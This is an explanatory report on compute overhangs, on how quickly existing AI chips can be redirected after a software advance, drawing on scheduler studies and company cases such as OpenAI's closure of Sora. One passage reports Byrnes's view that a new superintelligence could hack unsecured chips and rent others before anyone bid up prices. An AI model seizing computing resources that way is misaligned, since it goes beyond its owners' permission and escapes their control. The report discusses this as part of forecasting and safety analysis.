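# How Fast Existing Compute Can Be Redirected After a Sudden Software Advance

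## What is a compute overhang, and why does the speed of redirection matter?

A compute overhang, called a hardware overhang in older texts, exists when the computers needed to run or train a much more capable AI are already built and only the software is missing. If someone then develops the software, the owners of those computers can redirect them to it without waiting for new chip factories or data centers, and the amount of capable AI in the world can jump. Writers on AI have discussed overhangs since at least 2010, but few of them asked how long redirecting the computers takes. They mostly treated overhangs as a reason to expect a fast "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

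### Chips, clusters, training and inference

AI models run on chips that do many multiplications and additions at once. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally made for video games. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak speed of one H100. The compute stock is the total capacity, in H100-equivalents, of all AI chips installed and working at a given time. Companies group chips into clusters of thousands or more, joined by fast data links called the interconnect.

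A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training produces or improves those numbers, and inference runs the finished model to get outputs. During training, thousands of chips work on one set of weights and constantly exchange results, so a slow interconnect delays all of them. Inference can be split among small groups of chips that work independently. For example, a model with a trillion weights at one byte each fits in the memory of 13 H100s, and a company can run a second copy on another 13 without connecting the two groups.

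Redirection means moving installed chips from one job to another, whether or not their owner or user changes. A company redirects chips when it switches them from answering customers' questions to training a new model, and a cloud company does so when it takes chips from one tenant and rents them to another.

### Three kinds of software advance

"Software advance" means any new model, algorithm or training method that gets more from the same chips. How soon it can be used on those chips depends on the kind of advance.

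The simplest case is a software advance that comes as new model weights. The training is already done, and the weights are a file that runs on the same chips as the previous model, with much the same supporting software. Each chip can do better work as soon as the new weights replace the old ones. AI companies make this kind of switch on a smaller scale whenever they release a model.

A more efficient inference method leaves the model's abilities unchanged but reduces the computation needed for each answer, perhaps by storing the weights in fewer bits or skipping part of the arithmetic. Engineers first have to write and test new code, which may suit some chips better than others. Every chip that runs the code can then serve more users or run more copies of the model, without any new training.

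A new training method produces no benefit until a model has been trained with it. Somebody has to assemble a cluster with a good enough interconnect, stop whatever was running on it, adapt the method to that scale and complete a training run, which takes weeks or months for the largest models. The new weights then have to be copied to the chips that will run them. Compute therefore has to be redirected twice, first to one training cluster and later to the many chips used for inference.

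Let *R* be the compute that owners have redirected by a given date, and *c* the compute that one running copy of the AI needs. The number of copies on that date is *R*/*c*. If the advance is a set of new weights, *R* can start to grow on the first day. If it is more efficient inference, *c* falls. If it is a new training method, the number of copies stays at zero until the training run ends. That wait is the time to assemble the cluster plus the length of the run, which is the number of operations required divided by the cluster's actual speed. Real advances often combine these cases, and some increase the compute needed for inference. For example, models that reason at length before they answer came out of new training methods, and they need more compute per answer than the models they replaced.

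### The argument from 2010

The best early statement of why an overhang would matter came in October 2010, at a philosophy and computing conference in Munich. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, took apart an argument that they found in the writings of Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge, all of whom expected fast computers to bring about human-level AI fairly soon. ("Singularity" here means a runaway growth of machine intelligence, which many authors also call an intelligence explosion.) Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary posted the day after the talk, sets the argument out as follows:

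1. Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing, will deliver cheap processors with the power of a human brain by, say, 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, researchers will need at most three decades to develop human-level AI.
3. AI of that level will then set off an intelligence explosion.
4. So an intelligence explosion will come by 2070.

The conference paper is a little bolder, with two decades in place of three and human-level AI before 2060.

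Sandberg found the premise about cheap processors quite plausible, and the step from human-level AI to an explosion moderately plausible, because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast. The weak point was the step from hardware to software, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to write an intelligent program for it. The two authors found a real but loose link between better hardware and better AI. Chess, computer vision and text processing had all gained from faster machines, but better software often brought bigger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable growth in machine intelligence.

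They attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI progress, steps that have to happen one after another. A researcher has an idea, designs an experiment, and has to wait for the result before knowing what to try next. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand researchers working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand working for ten.

Whether an overhang develops depends on whether hardware or software is the constraint on human-level AI. If it is hardware, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as any machine can run it, so it will need close to the largest computer they can afford. They will have little left over for a second copy. Further growth has to wait for more hardware, and the intelligence explosion at first goes about as fast as Moore's law. If software is the constraint, hardware passes the level needed for human-level AI and keeps improving for years while the researchers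 are stuck. When they finally succeed, ordinary machines are far better than the program requires, and its owners can run many copies of it, or fast or large versions, "immediately afterwards".

An early singularity should therefore be slower than a late one. The more optimistic someone is about software, the earlier and more gradual they should expect AI's arrival to be. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity both late and smooth. The late case worried him more, because a breakthrough after decades of disappointment would find most societies unprepared and give an advantage to whoever moved first. He suggested deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possibility, but questioned who would want to do it.

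The reasoning holds up well as a conditional, but one part is out of date. It assumes that the machine that produces the first human-level AI can barely run it. With current methods, producing a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes two per weight for every token produced. A cluster that spent 100 days training a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore produce some 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days at the same efficiency. That is 300 billion a day, or roughly 35,000 copies each writing 100 tokens a second around the clock. Inference usually uses chips less efficiently, so the true figure would be lower, but still far more than one copy. An early, hardware-limited AI would therefore have an overhang in the cluster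 that had just trained it.

The chips of 2026 also differ from the spare capacity that Shulman and Sandberg pictured, which was general computing power that piled up while AI research stood still. Companies bought today's chips for AI, and most are already in use for AI work, so redirecting them means giving up that work.

### One assumption, several versions

Other writers took up the idea with small changes. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, where Shulman also worked, gave it as one of four reasons to expect a rapid transition after the first human-level AI. Salamon argued that a software mind can move to any available hardware, so if software is the bottleneck, machines able to run it at far more than human speed may already exist when it arrives. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to many more readers. Bostrom defined the speed of takeoff as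 the effort going into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because a project with working software can grow simply by taking over existing machines.

The definition most people now quote comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts. It describes a stock of hardware so large that its owners could switch it to powerful AI "as soon as the software is developed". In that case, once one powerful system exists, many probably do. The page also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare for a while.

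The entry *Computing Overhang* on the forum LessWrong instead emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones. Its example is a production-planning problem that, according to a 2010 report by advisers to the US president, became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. A factor of roughly 1,000 came from better processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. In the notation above, AI Impacts describes a stock of compute that has grown large before the software arrives, and the LessWrong entry describes a sudden fall in *c*. Either makes the possible number of copies large, and the two can occur together.

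All these versions assume something about *R*, namely that existing hardware will run the new AI with no delay, or a negligible one. Sandberg uses the phrase "immediately afterwards" and AI Impacts uses "as soon as", although the AI Impacts conclusion holds only "if such hardware is repurposed to AI". Sandberg's summary gives evidence on whether hardware improves AI, but neither it nor the AI Impacts page gives evidence on how long it takes to redirect hardware.

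It was reasonable to leave this out in 2010, when there was no large stock of AI chips to observe. But it is an empirical claim, and people can now check it by looking at how many hours, weeks or months companies have taken to move large fleets of GPUs from one use to another.

The speed of redirection determines how suddenly an overhang takes effect. If owners could redirect most existing compute in a few days, a software advance would have nearly its full effect before a government or a rival company understood what had happened. If redirection took a year or more, new data centers would open in the meantime, and the overhang would add to a build-out already under way rather than produce a jump. Speed also matters in a software intelligence explosion, the scenario in which AI keeps improving its own software, because each improvement has to be deployed on existing chips. Forethought's *Will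 AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that such progress could be especially rapid because it does not have to wait for new chips to be manufactured.

### Could the next advance need very little compute?

The argument so far assumes that powerful AI needs a lot of hardware. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might carry over to machines, thinks it may not. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, will never reach superintelligence, and that a different paradigm eventually will, with "shockingly little compute".

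Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm, and the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body. That one design, hardly changed since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees', let humans invent farming, science and rockets. So a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and nobody has yet worked out what it is. Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could do in 58 days. Ten H100s could do a thousandth of that in the same time, and forty could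 do it in about two weeks.

Byrnes also thinks that once the new paradigm does anything that looks impressive next to LLMs, reaching superintelligence will take only zero to 30 more person-years of research, which could take anywhere from no time to two years. His usual guess is that this will happen in 5 to 25 years.

If Byrnes is right, the overhang is enormous. He expects that the chips in existence by then could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. Redirection would hardly matter for the first system, because a small team could train it on hardware in its office. It would matter for what came next, and the chips' owners might not agree to it. Byrnes says a new superintelligence could hack chips that nobody else had yet hacked or secured, and rent others before anyone had bid up the price.

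The estimate of one gaming GPU is the shakiest part. Byrnes bases it on his own views about which computations the brain performs, which he defends at more length in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. One commenter objected that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, which at one byte each would take up 100 terabytes. That is the memory of 1,250 H100s. For Byrnes to be right, a working algorithm has to get by with a tiny fraction of a byte per synapse, which may be possible, but no one has shown it.

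The more common objection is that somebody with more money would find a clumsy version of such a powerful paradigm first. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, makes this case in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that before anyone has the complete algorithm, they will have a worse one that wastes compute. The worse algorithm is still valuable to a company with a giant cluster, which can compensate with scale and may well combine it with LLMs. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

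He backs this up with Go, where DeepMind's self-taught programs passed the best human players. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved them by two to four standard deviations of human skill, so going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI in general, he expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take closer to 40,000 times the compute. With requirements this large, a well-equipped company could well reach strongly superhuman AI before a small team does.

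Byrnes answers that parts of a brain-like algorithm may do nothing impressive until nearly all of them are in place, so the clumsy version would look like one more obscure research project and nobody would give it a large cluster. Another participant doubted this because evolution works by small steps, each useful in itself, which suggests that partial versions of the brain's algorithm also work. Someone else replied that the modern steam engine also developed by small steps, but a person who builds a copy piece by piece may get no motion until the last piece goes in.

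Byrnes also points out that valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that no one has proved despite its fame and a million-dollar prize. He adds that a proof that takes decades to find doesn't have to be intricate, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

The competition argument seems stronger overall. It assumes only that a half-working method would be noticeable and that companies are greedy, whereas Byrnes's argument assumes a sharp threshold for which the brain gives no direct evidence. Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of every larger group. He thought sudden advances in general were more likely, and gave about a 10 percent chance of a jump worth at least two years of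 overall AI progress, perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute (compute adjusted for better software), before AI can fully automate AI research.

Both sides' arguments depend on redirecting existing compute. Greenblatt says that while the new algorithms are still inefficient, progress may depend on how fast developers can scale up compute. He expects that to go fairly quickly if the big data centers built for LLMs are "still just lying around". The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the five years between the invention of the transformer, the design underlying LLMs, and the release of ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up. Since "we've already scaled up", he argues, a leading lab that bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects a few months of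 confusion while the labs tried out whatever proposals they already had.

That may well be right, but much of the argument depends on "quickly", and Alexander gives no estimate of how long redirection would take. The clusters will already be serving paying customers or partway through training runs, and some will be under contract to other companies. A method that differs enough from today's may also not run well on GPUs at all.

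## What has to happen before a chip can do a new job?

A GPU can switch jobs without any physical change. Its job is determined by the software and weights in its memory, and a new job can overwrite those in seconds. The other steps take most of the time. Someone has to decide to make the switch. The old job has to stop, and may first have to save a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can resume later. The new software and weights have to reach the chip, and chips that will work together have to connect to one another. Engineers have to test the new setup before it takes on real work.

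Most of these steps have published times, which add up to minutes within one well-run cluster. Moving a machine from one cluster to another takes longer, and finding enough neighboring GPUs for a big training run can be harder than everything else combined.

### Stopping the old job

In a large cluster, a program called a scheduler handles routine allocation by queuing jobs and assigning them to machines. A management decision to shrink or drop a product comes before this and can take far longer. The best recent figures on schedulers come from *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed six months of records from a cluster of 155,410 GPUs that 81 departments share at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. The median wait for machines was one second, and 90 percent of high-priority tasks got machines within 101 seconds.

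The cluster can respond this fast partly because the owners of some jobs have accepted interruptions. A department can pay full price for high-priority machines, which it keeps as long as it needs them, or less for low-priority machines, which the scheduler may take back at any time, a practice called preemption. After a shutdown signal, a low-priority job has 60 seconds to run any shutdown steps its owner has written. The average eviction took 13 seconds, and 95 percent took at most 48. Fewer than 5 percent overran the limit, and the system then ended them by force. Cloud companies sell GPUs on similar terms. Together AI's *Introducing preemptible compute* describes GPUs offered at half price, with five minutes to wind up work.

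Stopping an inference job loses little, since the machine can finish its current requests while new ones go elsewhere. Stopping a training job loses all progress since its last checkpoint unless the job saves a new one first. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that saves a checkpoint before it preempts a low-priority job.

A training checkpoint is bigger than the finished model because it also holds running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. A checkpoint for a trillion weights might take up 14 terabytes. The *open infra index* from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports a combined read speed of 6.6 tebibytes a second across 180 of its machines, which would reload such a checkpoint in about two seconds. Writing is usually slower, and so is most companies' storage, but saving or reloading a checkpoint should rarely take more than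 minutes.

### Copying the weights

Suppose a new model's weights take up one terabyte and each machine can send 50 gigabytes a second, the speed of a single 400-gigabit network link. Sending one copy then takes 20 seconds, so a single machine would need almost four days to send copies to 16,000 others in turn. If every machine that has a copy passes it on, the number of copies doubles every 20 seconds. After 14 doublings, 16,384 machines have a copy, which takes 280 seconds, or less than five minutes.

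Real systems can do better, because a machine can start passing the file on before it has received all of it. If the file is split into 1,000 pieces, each piece takes 0.02 seconds to send. With *k* pieces and 2^*n* machines, the best schedule takes *k* + *n* − 1 steps. For 16,384 machines (*n* = 14), that is 1,013 steps, or 20.3 seconds, and doubling the number of machines adds only one more step. *λScale* (2025) describes an inference system that spreads weights this way, and its machines start answering requests together while the weights are still arriving.

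The published times for whole fleets are in the same range. According to the documentation for *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI uses this software to update Kimi K2, its model with a trillion weights, across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending the weights of a model of the same size from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds. Each training GPU sends its share of the weights straight to the inference GPUs that need it, so no single machine becomes a bottleneck. The same transfer can take tens to hundreds of seconds with existing frameworks.

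Engineers built these tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. The inference GPUs that produce the attempts need new weights after each training step. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that Moonshot's machines alternate between producing attempts and training. So AI companies already replace the weights on large groups of chips many times during a single training run, and they could use the same tools for a software advance that came as new weights for a model of the same design.

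A machine that isn't already running the model takes longer. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that standard programs took 45 to 117 seconds to load a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights, stored in an 805-gigabyte file, onto a machine with four Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Even with the file already in the machine's ordinary memory, loading took at least 45 seconds, although the link to the GPUs could have carried the data in about 1.2 seconds. Loading was slow because the file consists of tens of thousands of separate blocks, and the programs handled them one by one.

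Zhu and colleagues therefore packed the weights into one continuous block and had each machine read from the one before it in a chain. This cut the time to fill several machines at once from 87 seconds to 0.32 seconds. They used at most nine machines, all in one rack, and links inside a rack are much faster than links between racks, so a fleet of 16,000 machines probably wouldn't load in under a second. But the result suggests that most of the normal delay comes from wasteful software, which a company in a hurry could fix.

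Distance adds only a few minutes. Choudhury and colleagues put the network bandwidth between Meta's regions at about a tenth of that between data centers within a region. At a tenth of the speed in the example, the first copy would take 200 seconds to reach a new region, and could then spread locally. Training data is a bigger problem for Meta, which has exabytes (millions of terabytes) of it and recalculates every day which regions should hold which parts. The text used to train a language model is far smaller. Ten trillion tokens take up perhaps 40 terabytes, which would take 13 minutes to send at 50 gigabytes a second. A large collection of video would take much longer.

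### Connecting, testing and taking on work

Before chips can share a job, software has to set up connections between them. Most programs use NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, which connects each pair of GPUs that will exchange data and finds a good route through the network. Zhu and colleagues found that this setup took 10 to 110 seconds before any weights could be transferred. They avoided the delay by letting each GPU read another's memory directly, which took about 10 milliseconds to set up.

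Slow values for the steps so far are 101 seconds of waiting for the scheduler, 60 for eviction, 117 for loading and 110 for connecting, or about six and a half minutes in total. This sum is rough because the figures come from different companies and machines, and it leaves out the time to download and start the software. When a department at Alibaba lends out a machine it doesn't need for a few hours, its software stays dormant on the machine, so the original job can restart without downloading anything.

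Testing time is harder to estimate. Engineers can check within minutes that a model loads and gives sensible answers, but a company may spend weeks testing a new model's quality and safety before letting customers use it. This delays the start of a large redirection, but the company can do most of the testing on a small share of its chips while the rest continue their old work.

A new model may also run well below its potential at first. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the inference program SGLang, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, generated about 113 tokens a second for a single user after engineers rewrote the low-level code. The engineers then trained a small helper model, usable only with K3, that predicts the next few tokens for K3 to check. This raised the speed to about 423 tokens a second. A more unusual model design would need more of this work, especially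 on chips that don't suit it.

### Which job gives way?

Busy clusters have few idle chips, so starting an urgent job usually means stopping another. Alibaba's scheduler is designed to waste as little work as possible. If a job uses *G* GPUs and saved its last checkpoint *t* minutes ago, stopping it wastes *G* × *t* GPU-minutes. Suppose an urgent task needs four GPUs. One machine is running a low-priority job on four GPUs that last saved 30 minutes ago, so stopping it would waste 120 GPU-minutes. Another is running two jobs on two GPUs each, which last saved 10 and 20 minutes ago. Stopping both would waste only 60 GPU-minutes, so the scheduler stops those two. In a comparison with a simpler scheduler that chose which jobs to stop at random, low-priority jobs finished in 24 percent less time, and high-priority jobs did no worse.

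Users at Alibaba mark nearly all training and nearly all customer-facing inference as high priority. The jobs that can be interrupted are mostly offline inference, such as generating data or evaluating models, where no customer is waiting. High-priority jobs take up 68 percent of the GPUs, and low-priority jobs bring the total to 93 percent. So about a quarter of the cluster, or some 39,000 GPUs, could switch to more urgent work within about a minute each without stopping any high-priority job.

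Those 39,000 GPUs would be far more useful for inference than for training. They are of many types, including many not made by Nvidia, and are spread over thousands of machines. A training job needs all its GPUs at the same time, so a job that needs 100 machines can't start with 99. Kubernetes, the open-source program that many companies use to manage clusters, normally places the parts of a job one at a time. *Gang scheduling and topology-aware placement for AI training in Kubernetes* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project, explains that this doesn't meet the needs of large training jobs. Companies have to add "gang scheduling", which places all the parts or none.

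GPUs used for training should also be close together. At Alibaba, 256 to 512 GPUs share a network switch, and an operation common in training ran with 27 percent more bandwidth when all its GPUs were under the same switch. Li and colleagues counted how many more 128-GPU jobs the cluster could have started. On Nvidia's H20 chips, it could have started 32 if the GPUs could be anywhere and 17 if each job had to fit under one switch. For 256-GPU jobs, the number fell from 15 to 4. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, no 128-GPU job would fit.

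Alibaba deals with part of this by shifting running jobs onto fewer machines, which frees whole machines for large jobs. The scheduler plans the moves in less than two minutes, and in a replay of two months of records, the moves reduced the number of partly filled machines by 20.2 percent. But the scheduler can't move the 40 percent of tasks that are business-critical. The records also exclude the training of Alibaba's largest models from scratch, which normally happens on separate clusters. They therefore don't show how fast the company could clear a cluster in the middle of a long training run, and its best chips are probably in those clusters.

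Meta had a similar problem across regions. Its researchers used to choose a region by hand, and high-priority jobs in the most overloaded region needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as it had. MAST, the scheduler that Choudhury and colleagues described in 2024, collects training jobs in one queue, compares possible placements in several regions and picks the best. The ratio in the most overloaded region fell to 0.98. Because Meta's training clusters are almost always full, MAST depends on having low-priority jobs it can stop to make room.

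### Ai2's redesign

All this works only if people tell the scheduler honestly which jobs matter, and those who want GPUs have reasons not to. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit, has thousands of Nvidia GPUs in clusters of 88 to 1,024. About 150 researchers share them, and at any moment they want two to three times as many GPUs as Ai2 has. Ai2's October 2026 post *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* explains what went wrong with the old scheduler, which ranked jobs by priority.

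Researchers at Ai2 gave up nothing by marking a job high priority, so eventually every job that ran was high priority, and lower-priority jobs got no GPU time. Researchers could also exempt jobs from preemption, up to a limit for each team. Some held GPUs they might want later by running jobs that did nothing, because debugging jobs took too long to start. When a machine needed repair, engineers often had to negotiate with the owner of the job on it. Ai2 tried giving important projects their own GPUs, but those sat idle whenever the project had nothing ready to run.

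The new system gives out shares of GPU time instead. Managers divide the total among programs, then each program's share among its projects. If a program has 70 percent of the total and one of its projects gets half of that, the project is entitled to 35 percent of all GPU time, however much others request. Researchers' protected time counts against their team's share, so anyone who leaves a job idle wastes their own team's time. Protection lasts for a guaranteed minimum run time, after which the scheduler can stop the job to make room for another.

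Park's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, reports the results of a 30-day trial. Teams received 98 percent of the GPU time Ai2 had promised them, and the worst-served of the 15 team allocations received 90 percent. One debugging job in ten waited more than two hours under the old scheduler and more than 30 seconds under the new one. The clusters stayed 98 percent occupied. Repairs that needed a person fell by 74 percent, because jobs now leave a faulty machine once their minimum time is up.

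Interactive sessions, in which a researcher works directly on a GPU, are now protected for at most eight hours, which users find less convenient. Free GPUs also now tend to be scattered, so large jobs wait longer. Ai2 was still looking into this.

This before-and-after comparison covers only one institute, Ai2, which did its own measuring, but a drop from two hours to 30 seconds is too large to be noise. It suggests that a good deal of the delay in a full cluster comes from the rules for sharing it. If Ai2's leaders wanted to put most of their GPUs on a new method, they could now change a few percentages, and the chips would move over as the minimum run times expired. Under the old rules, engineers might have had to argue with the owners of hundreds of high-priority jobs. The trouble with large jobs still matters, though, because a new training method would probably need them.

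### Lending chips between inference and training

People use AI services less at night, so some companies lend inference machines to researchers until the morning. *Aryl* (2022), an early design later renamed Lyra, shows the basic method. The system lends idle inference machines for training and takes them back when traffic rises, so any training work on them has to stop. Where possible, the scheduler therefore gives borrowed machines to training jobs that can run on a changing number of machines, and keeps fixed-size jobs on machines reserved for training.

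DeepSeek could use all of its machines for inference during the day, and every night it moved some of them to research and training. According to a DeepSeek text that Atlas Cloud reposted, inference for its V3 and R1 models used 278 machines at the peak and 226.75 on average in the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. Each machine had eight H800 GPUs, so inference used 2,224 GPUs at the peak and 1,814 on average. If the peak is about the size of the whole fleet, an average of 410 GPUs, or 18 percent, were free for other work.

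So a company can move hundreds of GPUs from inference to research and back every day while a popular service keeps running. For DeepSeek this was a useful amount of compute, equal to about a fifth of the 2,048 H800s on which it trained V3 and R1, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. The averages don't show how long each machine took to switch, or how many switched at once. The numbers are also small for the industry. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's engineers contrast the company with Google, Meta, xAI and others whose training clusters have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Clusters that size have more failures to deal with and more jobs to clear, and it's hard to know from DeepSeek's example how much time this would add.

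Runway, a US company that makes video-generation models, reports in *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) that it moves GPUs from inference to research each evening and returns them before the morning peak. Clearing a machine, removing it from one cluster and setting it up in the other takes 20 to 60 minutes, so Runway uses data from the previous seven days to predict demand and moves machines in advance.

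The delay arises because Runway chose to run inference and research on separate clusters. Dorsey and Kafonek write that if the two shared a cluster, handing over a GPU would be a scheduling decision, as it is at Alibaba. The separation prevents a faulty research job from taking down the service for customers, and it lets engineers try new drivers on the research side first. Companies with similar safeguards should expect similar delays, although in an emergency they could move many machines in parallel, and even an hour's delay is short compared with a training run of several weeks.

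The number of GPUs a company can take from inference depends on how long its customers will wait. The average wait is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the fraction of capacity in use, so going from 90 to 95 percent roughly doubles it. Bigger pools can run closer to full capacity because random rises and falls in demand partly cancel out. Dorsey and Kafonek estimate that a pool of four GPUs can run safely at up to about 70 percent of capacity, and a pool of 400 at more than 95 percent. A large AI company that plans well will therefore have little capacity to spare at its daily peak.

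Idle time is shrinking within training, too. *Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google Cloud now lets reinforcement learning jobs take turns on the same chips. When one job pauses, the software saves its state from the chip and restores another's. In early tests, this raised the share of time the chips were busy from about 40 to 70 percent. If more companies do this, there will be less idle compute to redirect, and using a software advance will mean displacing more work that somebody wants.

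Lending at night avoids that conflict, since it mostly moves chips that the old job didn't need. After a major advance, a company would want those chips during the day too. Krea, a small company that makes image-generation models, already puts training first and sends its customers' requests to outside providers whenever its researchers need the machines (Menezes, 2026, *The infrastructure behind Krea 2*). This works for one small company, but if all the large ones tried it in the same week, the outside providers would soon run out of GPUs.

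## How fast have AI companies moved their own chips?

AI companies can free some of their chips within days of deciding to, but the larger moves on record took from a month to most of a year. Most of that time went to giving customers notice, deciding whose work mattered most and learning to use the chips for something new, and very little went to stopping jobs and loading model weights. Companies rarely publish how many chips they moved, so the dates are more certain than the amounts.

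### OpenAI closes Sora

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, a video-generation app it had launched less than six months earlier. OpenAI gave no reason in its public message, which AP (2026) quoted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said more in a podcast interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He said OpenAI had a few times stopped projects that were going well because something more important was working or about to work. He mentioned that it gave up robotics for its language model GPT-3, and added, "It's always about compute."

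*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal feature by Jin and Toonkel (2026), reported that OpenAI was weeks from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed more chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. OpenAI released the model as GPT-5.5 on April 23, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirmed that the two were the same. The software advance in this case was a new set of weights, and OpenAI was freeing chips for it before it was finished.

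It isn't clear when OpenAI made the decision. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, praised Sora at length in an interview seven weeks before the announcement. The company updated the app's content policies the day before the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that in the week before the announcement, Simo told staff to pause all "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. Jin and Toonkel report that executives first planned to keep selling video generation through ChatGPT. The final decision therefore probably took a few weeks at most, although executives had been questioning Sora for longer.

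Carrying it out took longer. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26 as the day the app closed, 33 days after the announcement. OpenAI set a later closing date of September 24, six months after the announcement, for the API that let other companies' programs use Sora.

GPT-5.5 came out three days before the Sora app closed, so the final shutdown can't have supplied the chips for the model's launch. OpenAI must have used other chips, or reduced Sora's share while the app was still running. It could have reduced that share without anyone noticing, because Sora's user count had fallen from a peak of about a million to less than half that. If each user made as many videos as before, OpenAI no longer needed about half the chips that had served the peak.

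OpenAI probably freed up chips most quickly by canceling work that hadn't started. Sora's researchers were about to train a new video model for ChatGPT when OpenAI worked out the cost and canceled it. A company can reclaim chips set aside for a future training run without stopping a job or warning a customer.

OpenAI may have moved chips before the announcement, but this is unconfirmed. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had by then reportedly diverted Sora's processing to running Spud. The item draws on the Journal's reporting, but Jin and Toonkel write only that OpenAI needed to free up chips, which describes a plan. Spud had no customers before March 24, so any chips already running it were being used for training or internal tests.

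The reports also leave some doubt about whether the chips went to training or inference. The Journal feature and the DeepLearning.AI item both point to inference. The Information reported that Altman told staff on the day of the announcement that Spud's initial development was complete. Heath specifies that it had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Sora's chips therefore came too late for pretraining, but they could have helped with the next stage. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman describes Spud as a new base model that then goes through reinforcement learning. That stage is largely inference, because the model has to produce the attempts it learns from. Most of the chips therefore probably went to inference, whether or not it was part of training.

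The chips that had run Sora may not have run Spud (GPT-5.5) itself. OpenAI designed the model for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which join 72 GPUs with very fast links, and both trained and served it on them, according to *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published which chips Sora ran on. If they were older, they could have taken over the work of older models, leaving more of the new systems for GPT-5.5.

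Nobody has published the amount of compute either, but Sora's losses allow a rough guess. A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. At $2.50 an hour each, that would rent 1,000,000 / (24 × 2.50), or about 16,700 H100s. The true number could easily be half or twice that, since some of the loss went on other things and Sora's revenue paid for some of its chips. Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have well over a million GPUs online by the end of that year. Closing the app therefore probably freed only a percent or two of OpenAI's compute, plus whatever the canceled training run would have used.

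Closing Sora ended OpenAI's deal with Disney, which had agreed in December to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that no money had changed hands. Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement. Brockman said OpenAI kept image generation because it's built on the same design as the company's GPT language models, while Sora belonged to a separate branch of research that needed its own design. Even after the cut, he didn't expect to have enough compute for OpenAI's two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can carry out difficult tasks. Later in the year, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was looking for a way to bring the video model back.

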